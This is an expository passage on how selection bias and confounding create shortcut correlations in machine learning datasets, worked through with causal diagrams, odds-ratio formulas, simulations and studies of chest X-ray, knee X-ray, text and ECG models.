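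The survey illustrates sampling-induced correlations with a hypothetical dataset in which every waterbird photograph has a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does. Selection has made the signature a shortcut, since it predicts the label perfectly in this dataset despite having nothing to do with birds. The task is still well specified because the bird is visible and the model could ignore the signature.

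Chest X-rays are a likely real case. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "shortcut detectives", models used to test whether a property such as sharpness is enough to separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others. Sharpness and contrast each separated them in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists. Neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals. If the disease itself made X-rays sharper, sharpness should separate the images in those datasets too.

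One plausible explanation is that most of the positive images in COVIDx came from different places than the negative ones. Let W be the place an image came from and D the disease. The path is then X ← W → S ← D → Y, the same as in the pronoun task but with disease in place of gender. Here, though, the disease also leaves traces in the lungs, which the X-ray shows. A model trained on COVIDx could use either these traces or the sharpness, and the sharpness may be easier to use.

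The survey traces all sampling-induced correlations back to selection bias, but it uses the term broadly enough to include measurement errors and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants altered examples in the training data. An attacker who pastes a coloured patch onto some images and labels them all "horse" creates a correlation between patch and label, mostly by changing images rather than choosing which ones to include. In a causal diagram, arrows run from the attacker to both the image and the label, so poisoning is closer to a common cause. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because information about which images entered the sample wouldn't help against the patch.

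### Predicting diet from knee X-rays

An input can correlate with a label even if it shows none of the label's causes. For example, in a December 2024 paper on the risks of shortcuts in medical imaging, Hill and colleagues trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. Dartmouth Health, the hospital system where they worked, says that the X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large arthritis research project, and that the predictions have no medical basis.

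The networks nevertheless did better than chance. Medical Independent (2025) quotes an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the trait higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These figures are modest for a diagnostic model, but they are surprising because most people would expect 0.5.

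According to Medical Independent, the study examined how such models rely on confounding variables, including differences in X-ray equipment. It is easy to see how equipment could reveal something about diet. If clinics in different regions used different machines, and people in those regions ate differently, then the clinic would be a common cause of the image and the diet:

X ← clinic → Y

The patient's sex could do the same, since men tend to have larger knees and drink more beer. Both correlations also exist among people outside the study, but the one with the equipment would be useless at a new clinic with a different machine.

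The AUC doesn't show that common causes account for the whole effect. People chose whether to take part in the Osteoarthritis Initiative. If the state of their knees and their diet, or something related to it, both affected that choice, selection would have added a correlation between the two. The equipment is a more obvious explanation, but only data on people outside the study could show how much each contributed.

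The study also shows that saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, can mislead. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the study's predictions came with spurious saliency maps. A map that highlights part of the joint may look medically convincing even when the prediction is about beans.

Predicting diet from knee X-rays belongs in the "unspecified" row only in McMilin's looser sense of the word, which also covers her sentences about the doctor. Occupation is a clue to gender, and the X-ray machine a clinic uses is a clue to its patients' diet, so a strict reading would exclude both examples and leave the cell empty. The looser reading is more useful here because most people would say that a knee X-ray doesn't show what someone eats, even if it allows a slightly better guess.

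### Placing a real case

Some correlations fit neither column. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper about software for detecting shortcuts in medical images, mentions models that use chest drains to recognise pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects around a lung and makes it collapse. Doctors insert a drain to let the air out, so the drain is an effect of the disease and the path is disease → drain → image. This path involves no common cause or selection, but the drain is a poor basis for diagnosis because untreated patients don't have one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the general point that removing confounders won't remove every shortcut. The left-hand column should therefore cover every correlation in the target population, not just those produced by common causes, which are the most familiar source.

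The correct column can also depend on the population. The pneumonia classifier recognised hospitals by their metal tokens. If one of the hospitals treats sicker patients, the token does predict pneumonia among the hospitals' patients, and the hospital is a common cause. If the developers had instead taken mostly pneumonia cases from one hospital and mostly healthy patients from another, selection would have produced the same pattern. In either case, the token doesn't help at a hospital that doesn't use it. Whether a correlation is "real" can therefore only be judged after deciding where the model will be used.

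To find out which row a case belongs in, one can remove the intended feature and test how well the model still performs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking for baselines that do suspiciously well without it, such as models that answer questions about a film they were not shown. *Mask of Truth* applied this test to medical images by masking different regions. For chest X-rays, the scores gave strong evidence that networks could rely on parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis. If a model can still predict the label when the relevant part is gone, some other path must connect the image to the label.

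A failure to do so is less informative. In the same study, scores on masked photographs of the eye showed no sign of a shortcut in glaucoma detection, but a shortcut can still be hidden there, according to the study. A model may use the wrong feature of the right region. Masking also can't show that a trained model used the irrelevant parts when the relevant ones were available, especially if the researchers retrained it on the masked images.

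A common cause and a selection process can produce exactly the same joint distribution of inputs and labels in a dataset, so analyzing those two variables alone can't distinguish them. Comparing patients within one clinic can test whether the clinic matters, but not whether it matters for everyone or only for the people who were selected. Finding that out requires knowing how cases entered the dataset or having data on cases that didn't.

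The outside information is easy to get for the pronouns, because everyone knows that about half of all teenagers in 1953 were girls. It is harder to get for a patient whom no doctor tested for a heart attack, because someone has to follow the patient up to learn the label.

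## Calculating the correlation that selection creates

The strength of a selection-induced correlation depends on how often each kind of case enters the dataset. In an invented example, a country has 100,000 men and 100,000 women in both 1900 and 2000. A biographical record includes 1% of the men in both years, but 0.1% of the women in 1900 and 0.5% in 2000.

| Year | Men in the record | Women in the record | Share of women |
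|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 2000 | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |

A model that learns from the record will give "she" a probability of 9% for 1900 and 33% for 2000, even though women make up half the population in both years.

### The odds rule

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Odds make selection easier to calculate than probabilities do. To see why, recall the form of Bayes' rule from the first section:

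P(Y | x, S=1) = P(Y | x) × P(S=1 | x, Y) / P(S=1 | x)

Dividing the version for Y=1 by the version for Y=0, at the same input x, removes the overall selection rate P(S=1 | x). This leaves

odds of Y among selected cases = odds of Y in the population × P(S=1 | x, Y=1) / P(S=1 | x, Y=0)

Selection multiplies the odds of the label by the ratio of the two selection rates. In the example, the population odds of "woman" are 1 in both years. The ratio is 0.1% / 1% = 0.1 in 1900 and 0.5% / 1% = 0.5 in 2000. The odds in the record are therefore 0.1 and 0.5, which correspond to the 9% and 33% in the table.

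Only the ratio of the rates matters. A record with every man and half the women alive in 2000 would give the same 33% as one with 1% of the men and 0.5% of the women. A dataset with good coverage can therefore still contain the correlation if the rates differ.

The rule also covers the cases that selection leaves out. Schubert and colleagues apply it to both tested and untested patients for the unspecified component of their heart label. If a(x) is the testing rate among patients with the component and b(x) the rate among patients without it, selection multiplies the odds of having the component by a(x)/b(x) among tested patients and by (1 − a(x))/(1 − b(x)) among untested ones. When a(x) is larger than b(x), the first ratio is above 1 and the second below 1, so the component is more common than normal among tested patients and rarer than normal among untested ones.

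How much the untested patients differ from the population depends on how many patients doctors test. In the biographical record, the ratio for women left out in 1900 is 0.999 / 0.99, which is almost exactly 1, because nearly everyone is left out. In the hospital from the first section, half the people with pneumonia alone were admitted, compared with 10% of those with neither condition. The ratio for people at home was therefore 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56, which lowered the probability of pneumonia among those without kidney stones from 10% to 5.8%.

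A correlation requires a comparison between two inputs. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, prove the corresponding rule for the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label at one input divided by the odds at another. Writing s₁₁ for the selection rate when input and label are both 1, s₁₀ for the rate when only the input is 1, and so on, the rule is

odds ratio among selected cases = odds ratio in the population × (s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁)

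The last factor measures how much input and label interact in their effect on selection. In the record, this factor is (0.5% × 1%) / (1% × 0.1%) = 5, so the odds of "she" are five times as high in 2000 as in 1900. In the hospital, it is (0.75 × 0.10) / (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.3, so kidney stones appear to cut the odds of pneumonia by 70%. Jiang and Ding note that the factor was above 1 in Berkson's numerical examples, so his two diseases appeared positively associated.

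Epidemiologists call this factor the selection bias odds ratio. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* explains that the classical correction divides the observed odds ratio by it. The selection rates are hard to calculate because they depend on people whom the researchers often never observed. In that study of people with severe COVID-19, the researchers calculated some rates from data on deaths without a hospital stay, but used plausible ranges for others.

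### When selection creates no correlation

The odds rule explains why year and gender stay independent if the selection rate is one factor for the year times another for gender. The ratio of the two genders' selection rates is then the same for every year, so selection changes the odds of gender by the same factor in each year.

Suppose the record grows to include 3% of men in 2000 instead of 1%, and women are still included at a tenth of the men's rate. The record then has 1,000 men and 100 women for 1900, and 3,000 men and 300 women for 2000. Women make up 9% of the entries in both years.

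Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, show that a constant ratio also protects the coefficients in several common kinds of regression. They write the selection rate as

log P(S=1 | X, Y) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the separate effects of input and label on selection, and δ₃ is their interaction. If β is the true regression coefficient of the label on the input, then among selected cases it becomes

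- β + δ₃ in a logistic regression, where the label is yes or no;
- β + δ₃ in a Poisson regression, where the label is a count;
- β + δ₃σ² in a linear regression, where the label is a continuous quantity with residual variance σ².

If δ₃ is zero, the coefficient is correct in all three, however large δ₁ and δ₂ are. In that case δ₂ changes only the intercept, which sets the overall level of the prediction. In the original record, with 1900 coded as 0 and 2000 as 1, δ₃ is the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.6, so a logistic regression would estimate a year coefficient of about 1.6 when the true one is zero.

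The constant ratio preserves odds ratios but not ratios of probabilities. Suppose a label has a probability of 10% at one input and 20% at another, and cases with the label are ten times as likely to enter the data as cases without it. In the selected data, these probabilities become 53% and 71%. The odds ratio is still 2.25, but the label is only 1.4 times as likely at the second input instead of twice as likely. The ratio of probabilities doesn't change in an unspecified task, because the two probabilities start out equal and remain equal.

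The simplest constant ratio is 1, which means that the label doesn't affect selection. *Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias* gives an example from a trial of osteoarthritis screening in primary care. About 12.3% of eligible patients in the screening arm, and 16.0% in the control arm, joined the trial and stayed for six months. If patients with high and low pain took part at the same rate within each arm, this difference would not bias the comparison between the arms. But if patients with high pain took part equally often in both arms, and the screening arm's lower participation came from patients with low pain, selection would make the screening arm's results look worse. We can't tell which happened from the participation rates of the two arms.

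A constant ratio requires the effects of the input and the label on selection to multiply, which is impossible when the rates are high. Either condition alone raised the hospital admission rate from 10% to 50%, a factor of five, so a constant ratio would require a rate of 250% for people with both. If each condition instead added 40 percentage points, the rate for people with both would be 90% and the odds ratio among inpatients would be 0.36.

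Jiang and Ding turn this into a rule for the direction of the bias. If the input and the label each make selection more likely, and having both raises the selection rate by no more than the sum of their separate effects, the odds ratio among selected cases is at most the true one. They apply the rule to a study of sudden infant death in which mothers who had taken antibiotics during pregnancy had 1.42 times the odds of losing a child. If antibiotic use and infant death each made a family more likely to enter the study, and their combined effect was no more than the sum of their separate effects, the true odds ratio is at least 1.42. One can often judge the direction of the bias this way without knowing any of the selection rates.

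### McMilin's five equations

McMilin illustrates the effect of selection with a small simulation based on the causal diagrams in the previous section. Its variables are continuous numbers instead of years and pronouns. N(0,1) stands for a fresh random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and α is 10:

1. G := α × N(0,1)
2. W := (α/2) × N(0,1)
3. S := 1 if W + G + N(0,1) > 2α, otherwise 0
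4. X := W + γG + N(0,1)
5. Y := γX + G + N(0,1)

The first equation generates G, the cause of the label, with a standard deviation of 10. The second generates W, the circumstance that has nothing to do with the label, with a standard deviation of 5. W and G come from separate draws, so they are independent. McMilin gives W half the spread of G to make it less likely that associations along different paths cancel out by chance.

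The third equation adds W, G and a little noise, and a case enters the dataset only if the total is above 20. This makes S a common effect of W and G. The fourth equation generates the input, and the fifth generates the label. Both contain γ, which sets the strength of the arrows from G to the input and from the input to the label. With γ = 0, the input reflects only W and noise, so the task is unspecified. McMilin uses γ = 1 for the well-specified task.

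McMilin presents the results as plots, but it is possible to calculate them exactly. Elwert and Segarra (2020), in *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection*, give a formula for how keeping only the cases above a threshold changes the covariance of normal variables. For a selection score T and any two variables A and B, it amounts to

Cov(A, B | selected) = Cov(A, B) − ψ × Cov(A, T) × Cov(B, T) / Var(T)

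The number ψ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on how high the threshold is. If t is the threshold in standard deviations of T, and λ is the height of the standard normal curve at t divided by the area to its right, then ψ = λ(λ − t). (The general version in Elwert and Segarra's appendix has a misprint: the exponent in the definition of κ should be +1/2, not −1/2. Their own results use κ = 1, so they aren't affected.)

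Applying the formula to McMilin's equations gives the following results, none of which she reports as numbers:

- **Share selected.** T = W + G + N(0,1) has a variance of 25 + 100 + 1 = 126, so the threshold of 20 is 1.78 standard deviations above the mean. About 3.7% of cases exceed it, whereas McMilin says about 5%. Here λ is 2.18 and ψ is 0.87.
- **W and G.** Their covariance goes from 0 to −0.87 × 25 × 100 / 126, or −17.3. Their variances fall to 20.7 and 30.8, so the correlation goes from 0 to about −0.69.
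- **Unspecified task.** The slope of the best straight line for predicting Y from X goes from 0 to about −0.80.
- **Well-specified task.** The slope goes from 1.79 to 1.76.

The gap between 3.7% and 5% hardly matters. With a threshold that admitted exactly 5%, the correlation between W and G would be −0.67.

The correlation is negative because, as in the hospital example, a case with a low W needs a high G to be selected. In the unspecified task, a low X suggests a low W, and so, among the selected cases, a high G and a high Y. The size of the slope, −0.80, depends on the chosen variances and the sharp threshold, so it doesn't predict how strongly the year affects a language model. The sign also differs from McMilin's hypothesis about the pronouns, in which the proportion of women rises with the year.

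The result depends less than one might expect on excluding 96% of the cases. Elwert and Segarra note that ψ reaches 0.5 when selection excludes 29% of the cases. Using this value in McMilin's equations gives a slope of −0.42 in the unspecified task, more than half the value in the original simulation. An extremely high threshold would bring ψ close to 1 and the slope to about −0.94.

### Why the well-specified task seems immune

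McMilin concludes that selection greatly affects the relationship between input and label in the unspecified task, but leaves it "largely unaffected" in the well-specified one. The figures for γ = 0 and γ = 1 agree with her. But she tried only those two values, and the same formula gives the slope for any other:

| γ | Slope in the population | Slope among selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
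| 0.25 | 1.03 | −0.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 1.66 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| 1.5 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 2.59 |

At γ = 0.5, the input contains a cause of the label and also affects the label directly. X explains about 68% of the variance of Y in the population, but selection still removes more than three quarters of the slope. At γ = 0.25, selection reverses the slope's sign. Selection can therefore badly distort the slope even when the task is far from unspecified.

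The slope persists at γ = 1 because the input X is then almost the same as the selection score T. Each is W + G plus its own noise, so their correlation is 0.99. Selecting on T is nearly the same as selecting on X, and selection that depends only on the input doesn't harm a predictor.

At γ = 0.5, G has half as much weight in the input as in the selection score. Of two cases with the same X, the one with the higher G therefore has the higher score and is more likely to enter the dataset. This matters most when X is low, where only cases with an unusually high G enter. Those cases also have an unusually high Y, which raises the low end of the line and flattens it. When γ is above 1, G has more weight in the input than in the selection score, and the bias makes the line slightly too steep.

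Changing the selection rule confirms this explanation. Suppose a high W made selection less likely, so that the third equation used G − W instead of W + G. The selected share would still be 3.7% and γ would still be 1, but X would no longer match the selection score, and the slope would fall from 1.79 to 1.55.

This doesn't undermine the earlier argument about the word "aunt", because that word reveals the person's gender completely and a language model can read "aunt" and "1953" separately, whereas the simulation merges W and G into a single number. The table shows some of the same protection at high values of γ, where X consists mostly of G and the bias is small compared with the slope. But most real inputs fall between "aunt" and no clue at all, and the simulation gives no reason to expect those inputs to be free of the bias.

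An experiment with real text supports the same conclusion. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) created correlations in three collections of text purely by choosing which examples to keep. The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, the topic of a news article, and the genre of a film from its plot. For each collection, they picked a feature of the text and kept examples so that the feature agreed with the label in 70% of one half of the training data and 90% of the other. In the test examples, the feature always disagreed with the label.

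News articles contain plenty of evidence about their topic, and plot summaries about their genre. Even so, standard training did at least 6.9 percentage points worse on the test examples in all three collections than a method that discourages reliance on features whose usefulness varies between the two halves. This suggests that the standard models had learned the correlation that selection created. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so a model that could adapt fully to the task might have relied on the correlation less. The result still shows that a model won't necessarily use only the evidence about the topic or genre, even when the input contains plenty of it.

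### More data from the same source

The examples so far use known selection rates. Usually the analyst has only the dataset and has to judge from its counts whether selection has distorted it. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a statistical test for this in text datasets, based on a simple model of how people introduce bias when they gather data.

Gardner and colleagues model a person who draws an example at random from an unbiased source, in which every word appears equally often with both labels. If the example contains a particular word and has the label 0, the person rejects it with probability r and draws another. For instance, someone collecting film reviews might tend to skip negative ones that contain the word "amazing". Gardner and colleagues don't claim that people actually think this way, only that the resulting data resemble what biased collection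 produces.

Among the examples that contain the word, the label 1 then has a probability of

1 / (2 − r)

The population odds of label 1 are 1, and selection keeps cases with label 0 at 1 − r times the rate of cases with label 1. By the odds rule, the odds after selection are therefore 1 / (1 − r). The probability of label 1 is then 67% when r = 0.5 and 53% when r = 0.1.

To test whether a word's labels differ from the expected share p₀, Gardner and colleagues compute

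z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p̂ is the observed share of the label among the n examples with the word. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, and it shrinks as n grows. Take a mild bias of r = 0.1, for which the true share in the biased data is 52.6%. The expected value of z is then:

| Examples with the word | Expected z |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 |
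| 100,000 | 16.6 |

The bias is indistinguishable from chance with 100 examples and unmistakable with 100,000, but the share is still 52.6%. More data makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With three labels, p₀ is one third. Testing 28,000 words at once would produce many false alarms, so they used a very strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. Many words still exceeded it. Some were strong signals, such as "nobody" for contradiction. Others were common words that deviated only slightly from p₀, such as "for" and "to", which had the highest z values for the neutral label.

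They also tested whether models had learned these associations. For each label, they gave a trained model the 50 words with the highest z values and the 50 with the lowest, one word at a time. On SNLI, the average probability the model assigned to the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points for the one label they tested. They attribute the smaller difference mainly to the amount of data, although they also used a different model for each dataset. Single words are very unnatural inputs, so a model may respond differently to the same words in a sentence.

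In a footnote, Gardner and colleagues report that a random 24% of SNLI contains many fewer of these artefacts, which they take as support for their result that larger datasets are more likely to have them. The result holds under their definition, which counts a word as an artefact only if its deviation is statistically significant. But a random subset has the same underlying bias as the whole, and fewer words pass the test only because there are fewer examples of each. Shrinking a dataset to avoid artefacts would therefore make the bias harder to detect without reducing it.

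Recruiting more people to write or collect the examples is more promising. If each person has different habits, their biases tend to cancel out. But Gardner and colleagues point out that this fails when people share the same biases, for instance because they read the same instructions or live in the same society. If most authors in 1900 wrote mainly about men, adding more authors from 1900 wouldn't have made the record much more balanced.

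The test depends heavily on the choice of p₀. Gardner and colleagues assume that in a true test of language understanding no single word should give any information about the label, so they treat every such correlation as spurious. They accept that "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but argue that a model which relies on it hasn't understood the review. The correlation still holds in the target population, so it is useful to someone who only wants to classify film reviews. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing (2022)* objects to removing all such correlations. It argues that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place, while too much discards meaningful signal. A high z therefore shows that a share differs from p₀, but not that selection caused the difference.

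For the pronouns, p₀ is easier to defend, since women make up about half the population in any year. But to test for a correlation between year and gender, an analyst has to compare the years with each other, not with 50%. In the constant-ratio record, 1900 has 1,000 men and 100 women, which gives a z of 27 for the share of men, and 2000 gives an even larger z. Both years differ significantly from 50%, although year and gender are uncorrelated in that record.

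## Testing a clinical classifier on patients outside the selected sample

Examining the cases that selection left out helps show whether selection created a correlation. Schubert and colleagues could do this for heart patients because one of their datasets includes ECGs and later health records for patients whom no doctor had sent for the decisive test. Their models ranked the tested patients fairly well but ranked the untested ones worse than chance.

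### Labels that exist only for tested patients

Doctors must thread a thin tube to the heart to confirm a blocked coronary artery by angiography. This procedure, cardiac catheterisation, is invasive, so doctors reserve it for patients they suspect of having a blockage. Everyone else leaves the hospital with an ECG but no definite coronary diagnosis.

Machine learning researchers call such labels selective, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). They also occur outside medicine. A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant turns up for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that this makes new systems hard to evaluate, because the data come from the decision system that the new one is supposed to improve.

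*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) treats the problem as a special case of sample selection bias. It adds that some kinds of people may never appear in the labelled data because the decision about them is so easy. For example, no doctor would catheterise a healthy 20-year-old with an obviously pulled muscle. But unlike the people whom no author wrote about, untested patients leave records, so the hospital has their ECGs and lacks only the labels.

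Doctors also know things that the model doesn't. They hear the patient describe the pain, and they see blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same complication for judges, who may know more about a defendant than the recorded data show. In a causal diagram of the heart patients, the path from the ECG (X) to the unspecified component of the label (Y_U) is

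X → S ← symptoms ← Y_U → Y

The path is open among tested patients because S, the decision to test, is a collider.

If a patient with a normal ECG was catheterised, the doctor must have had another reason, such as alarming symptoms, and that reason makes disease more likely. A patient with a clearly abnormal ECG could have been catheterised because of the ECG alone. A model trained only on the ECGs of catheterised patients can therefore learn to associate a normal ECG with disease.

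### A simulation of selective testing

Schubert and colleagues first showed this in a simulation. The input x runs from 0 to 1 and represents how much an ECG resembles visible disease. Patients without the unspecified component have a 5% chance of having the visible component at x = 0, rising steadily to 35% at x = 1. The unspecified component is equally common at every x, and no patient has both components.

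Doctors also notice a warning sign that isn't in the model's inputs. It is present in 90% of patients with the unspecified component and 10% of the others. Under fully selective testing, doctors test 90% of the patients with the sign. They test patients without it at a rate that depends on the ECG, from 5% at x = 0 to 90% at x = 1.

The paper reports its results as AUCs, but its settings are enough to calculate the risks. If the unspecified component accounts for 70% of all positive cases, 31.8% of patients have it. Of 1,000 patients at x = 0, 318 have the component and 682 don't. Doctors test 259 of the 318 but only 92 of the 682, so 74% of the tested patients have the component. The few with visible disease bring the total risk among tested patients to 75%. Of the 649 untested patients, only 59 have the component, and the total risk is 14%.

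At x = 1, doctors test 90% of patients with or without the warning sign. Selection then makes no difference, and the risk is 56% in every group. The same calculation at other values of x gives:

| Input x | Risk among all patients | Risk among tested patients | Risk among untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 75% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 60% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 51% | 54% | 39% |
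| 1 | 56% | 56% | 56% |

A model that perfectly estimates risk among tested patients would give its highest scores to patients with the most normal ECGs, even though untested patients with such ECGs are the least likely to be ill.

The ranking of two inputs reverses only if the unspecified component falls by more between them than the visible component rises. From x = 0 to x = 1, the share of tested patients with the unspecified component falls by 42 percentage points, from 74% to 32%, while the share with the visible component rises by 23 points, from 1% to 24%. The total risk therefore falls by 19 points.

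Schubert and colleagues report that the model has an AUC of 0.38 among untested patients, well below the 0.5 of random guessing. A score based on the visible component alone has an AUC of about 0.64 on the same patients, even though the disease being predicted includes the unspecified cases.

They also varied how selective the testing was, from a coin toss for every patient to the policy described above. A little selectivity slightly improved the AUC among untested patients, because it removed some of the unspecified cases that no model could have ranked. More selectivity lowered the AUC, which dropped below 0.5 at about 60% of full selectivity. When they held testing at full selectivity and varied the share of positive cases that were unspecified, the AUC fell below 0.5 once that share reached roughly 35–40%.

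As the odds rule implies, neither condition alone reverses the ranking. If doctors test at random, the unspecified component is equally common among tested patients at every x. If there is no unspecified component, the warning sign gives no information about the disease, so doctors can act on it without reversing the ranking.

### Two groups of patients

One of the two sources of real data, the Chongqing dataset, comes from a university hospital in China and contains 19,955 ECGs from 18,909 patients who all had an angiography between 2015 and 2024. Every patient therefore has a detailed diagnosis, but the dataset contains no untested patients. About 18,000 ECGs remained after Schubert and colleagues removed incomplete records.

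The Nightingale dataset comes from the emergency department of an American academic hospital and contains both groups:

| | Catheterised within 10 days | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| ECGs | 4,818 | 102,925 |
| Emergency visits | 2,437 | 65,854 |
| Patients | 2,157 | 42,671 |
| Artery opened or bypassed | 32.7% of visits | Not applicable |
| Major cardiac event within 30 days | 49.7% of visits | 12.7% of visits |
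| Death within 30 days | 5.4% of visits | 4.6% of visits |

"Untested" patients had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test, which records how the heart responds to exertion. Patients who had only a stress test belong to neither group. In the table, 96% of visits are untested, so a model meant for everyone who comes to the emergency department would mostly rank the kind of patients its training data left out.

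The training label for the Nightingale models was revascularisation within 10 days, either by opening the artery with a stent or by bypassing it surgically. Untested patients have no such label, so Schubert and colleagues evaluated the models on them using major adverse cardiovascular events (MACE) in the 30 days after the visit. They chose these events because a missed case of acute coronary syndrome can lead to further heart damage, a dangerous heart rhythm or death.

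### Rankings that reverse

The researchers trained three models on the catheterised patients. Each started from a foundation model, a large network that had learned general features of ECGs from other recordings.

| Model | AUC for revascularisation, catheterised | AUC for MACE, untested | AUC for death, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
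| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.387 |

All three models did well on patients like those in their training data. Among patients who had not been catheterised, all three tended to give higher scores to people who went on to have fewer cardiac events. The effect was small for ST-MEM and large for ECGFlow. Testing the models only on held-out catheterised patients would not have revealed this.

In a separate experiment, Schubert and colleagues varied the label by training one model for each of several diagnoses in the Chongqing data. They then applied all the models to the American patients without further training. The diagnoses included STEMI, unstable angina, NSTEMI (a heart attack without the characteristic ECG pattern of STEMI) and occlusion myocardial infarction, or OMI (a heart attack in which an artery is suddenly blocked completely or almost completely). OMI overlaps with both STEMI and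 NSTEMI. The broad label, acute coronary syndrome, covered STEMI, NSTEMI and unstable angina.

| Training label | AUC for that label, Chongqing | AUC for MACE, catheterised | AUC for MACE, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEMI | 0.908 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| OMI | 0.866 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| NSTEMI | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

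The models for the three kinds of heart attack ranked untested patients usefully, with AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. The unstable-angina model ranked them worse than chance, and the broad model was barely better than chance.

The AUC can hide the difference between a useless score and a misleading one, so it helps to divide the untested patients into ten equal groups by score. From the lowest-scoring group to the highest, the share with a cardiac event rose from 2.7% to 30.5% for the OMI model and fell from 34.3% to 5.7% for the unstable-angina model. For the broad model the curve was U-shaped, with more events at both ends than in the middle. The broad model separates patients by risk quite well but gives some of the sickest the lowest scores, so its AUC is only 0.517, close to chance.

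The NSTEMI model held up almost as well as the STEMI model, which is a little surprising because Schubert and colleagues had listed NSTEMI, along with unstable angina, as a diagnosis that an ECG may not directly reveal. The NSTEMI model's AUC of 0.737 in Chongqing suggests that the ECG contains a moderate signal of NSTEMI, which may be enough for the model to hold up.

### Other explanations for the reversal

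The results fit the theory, but they don't show that it explains the whole effect. The biggest complication is that the comparison for the three Nightingale models changes both the patients and the outcome, from revascularisation among catheterised patients to MACE among untested patients. A model could predict one outcome well and the other poorly even if doctors had tested patients at random.

The outcome a model is trained to predict can affect which patients it ranks highest. In *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared ECG models on the Nightingale data by the 5% of patients each ranked highest. Two models trained to predict MACE within 90 days agreed on about half of these patients. The overlap was only 14% between one of those models and a third, trained to predict long-term cardiovascular death. The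 third model was also trained on different data, so the outcome may not account for all of the difference in overlap.

For the Chongqing models, we can separate the effect of changing the outcome from that of changing the patients, because Schubert and colleagues also report AUCs for MACE among catheterised patients. The broad model's AUC among these patients was 0.687 for revascularisation and 0.573 for MACE. Its AUC for MACE among untested patients was 0.517, so about two thirds of the total drop came from changing the outcome and one third from changing the patients. The unstable-angina model's AUC for MACE was already below 0.5 among catheterised patients, at 0.402, and fell to 0.310 among untested patients. Both models therefore did worse on untested patients, but the difference is smaller than the headline figures suggest. The paper gives no such figures for the three Nightingale models.

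The same outcome can mean different things for tested and untested patients. Catheterised patients often receive treatment, so if a model correctly gives a patient a high score and a stent then prevents a heart attack, the patient counts against the model. This would lower the AUC among tested patients, so the true drop at the boundary may be larger than measured. Among untested patients, many cardiac events are unrelated to a missed diagnosis. Some of these patients may have been too frail for an invasive test, or doctors may already have known that they had a different heart problem. Many missed cases also don't lead to an event within 30 days. The reversal doesn't depend on one definition of MACE, since it also appeared for deaths and, for two of the three Nightingale models, for cardiac events confirmed by troponin, but these outcomes are also imperfect stand-ins for a missed diagnosis.

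It is also unclear whether hidden symptoms produced the misleading correlation. In the Chongqing training data, 35% of ECGs came from patients with unstable angina, 15% from patients with a heart attack and 50% from patients with neither. A model can therefore predict unstable angina better than chance by recognising heart attacks and ruling them out. Heart attacks make up 23% of the ECGs without unstable angina. If a model ranked unstable angina above a heart attack 85% of the time and otherwise performed at chance, its AUC would be 0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.5, or 0.58, compared with the actual figure of 0.62.

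Selection would still be the cause in that case, because it makes heart attacks so common in the training data. In a large set of Swedish emergency ECGs, only about 1% came from patients with a confirmed heart attack, and ruling those out would leave the AUC at almost exactly 0.5. But doctors wouldn't need to have acted on anything the ECG doesn't show.

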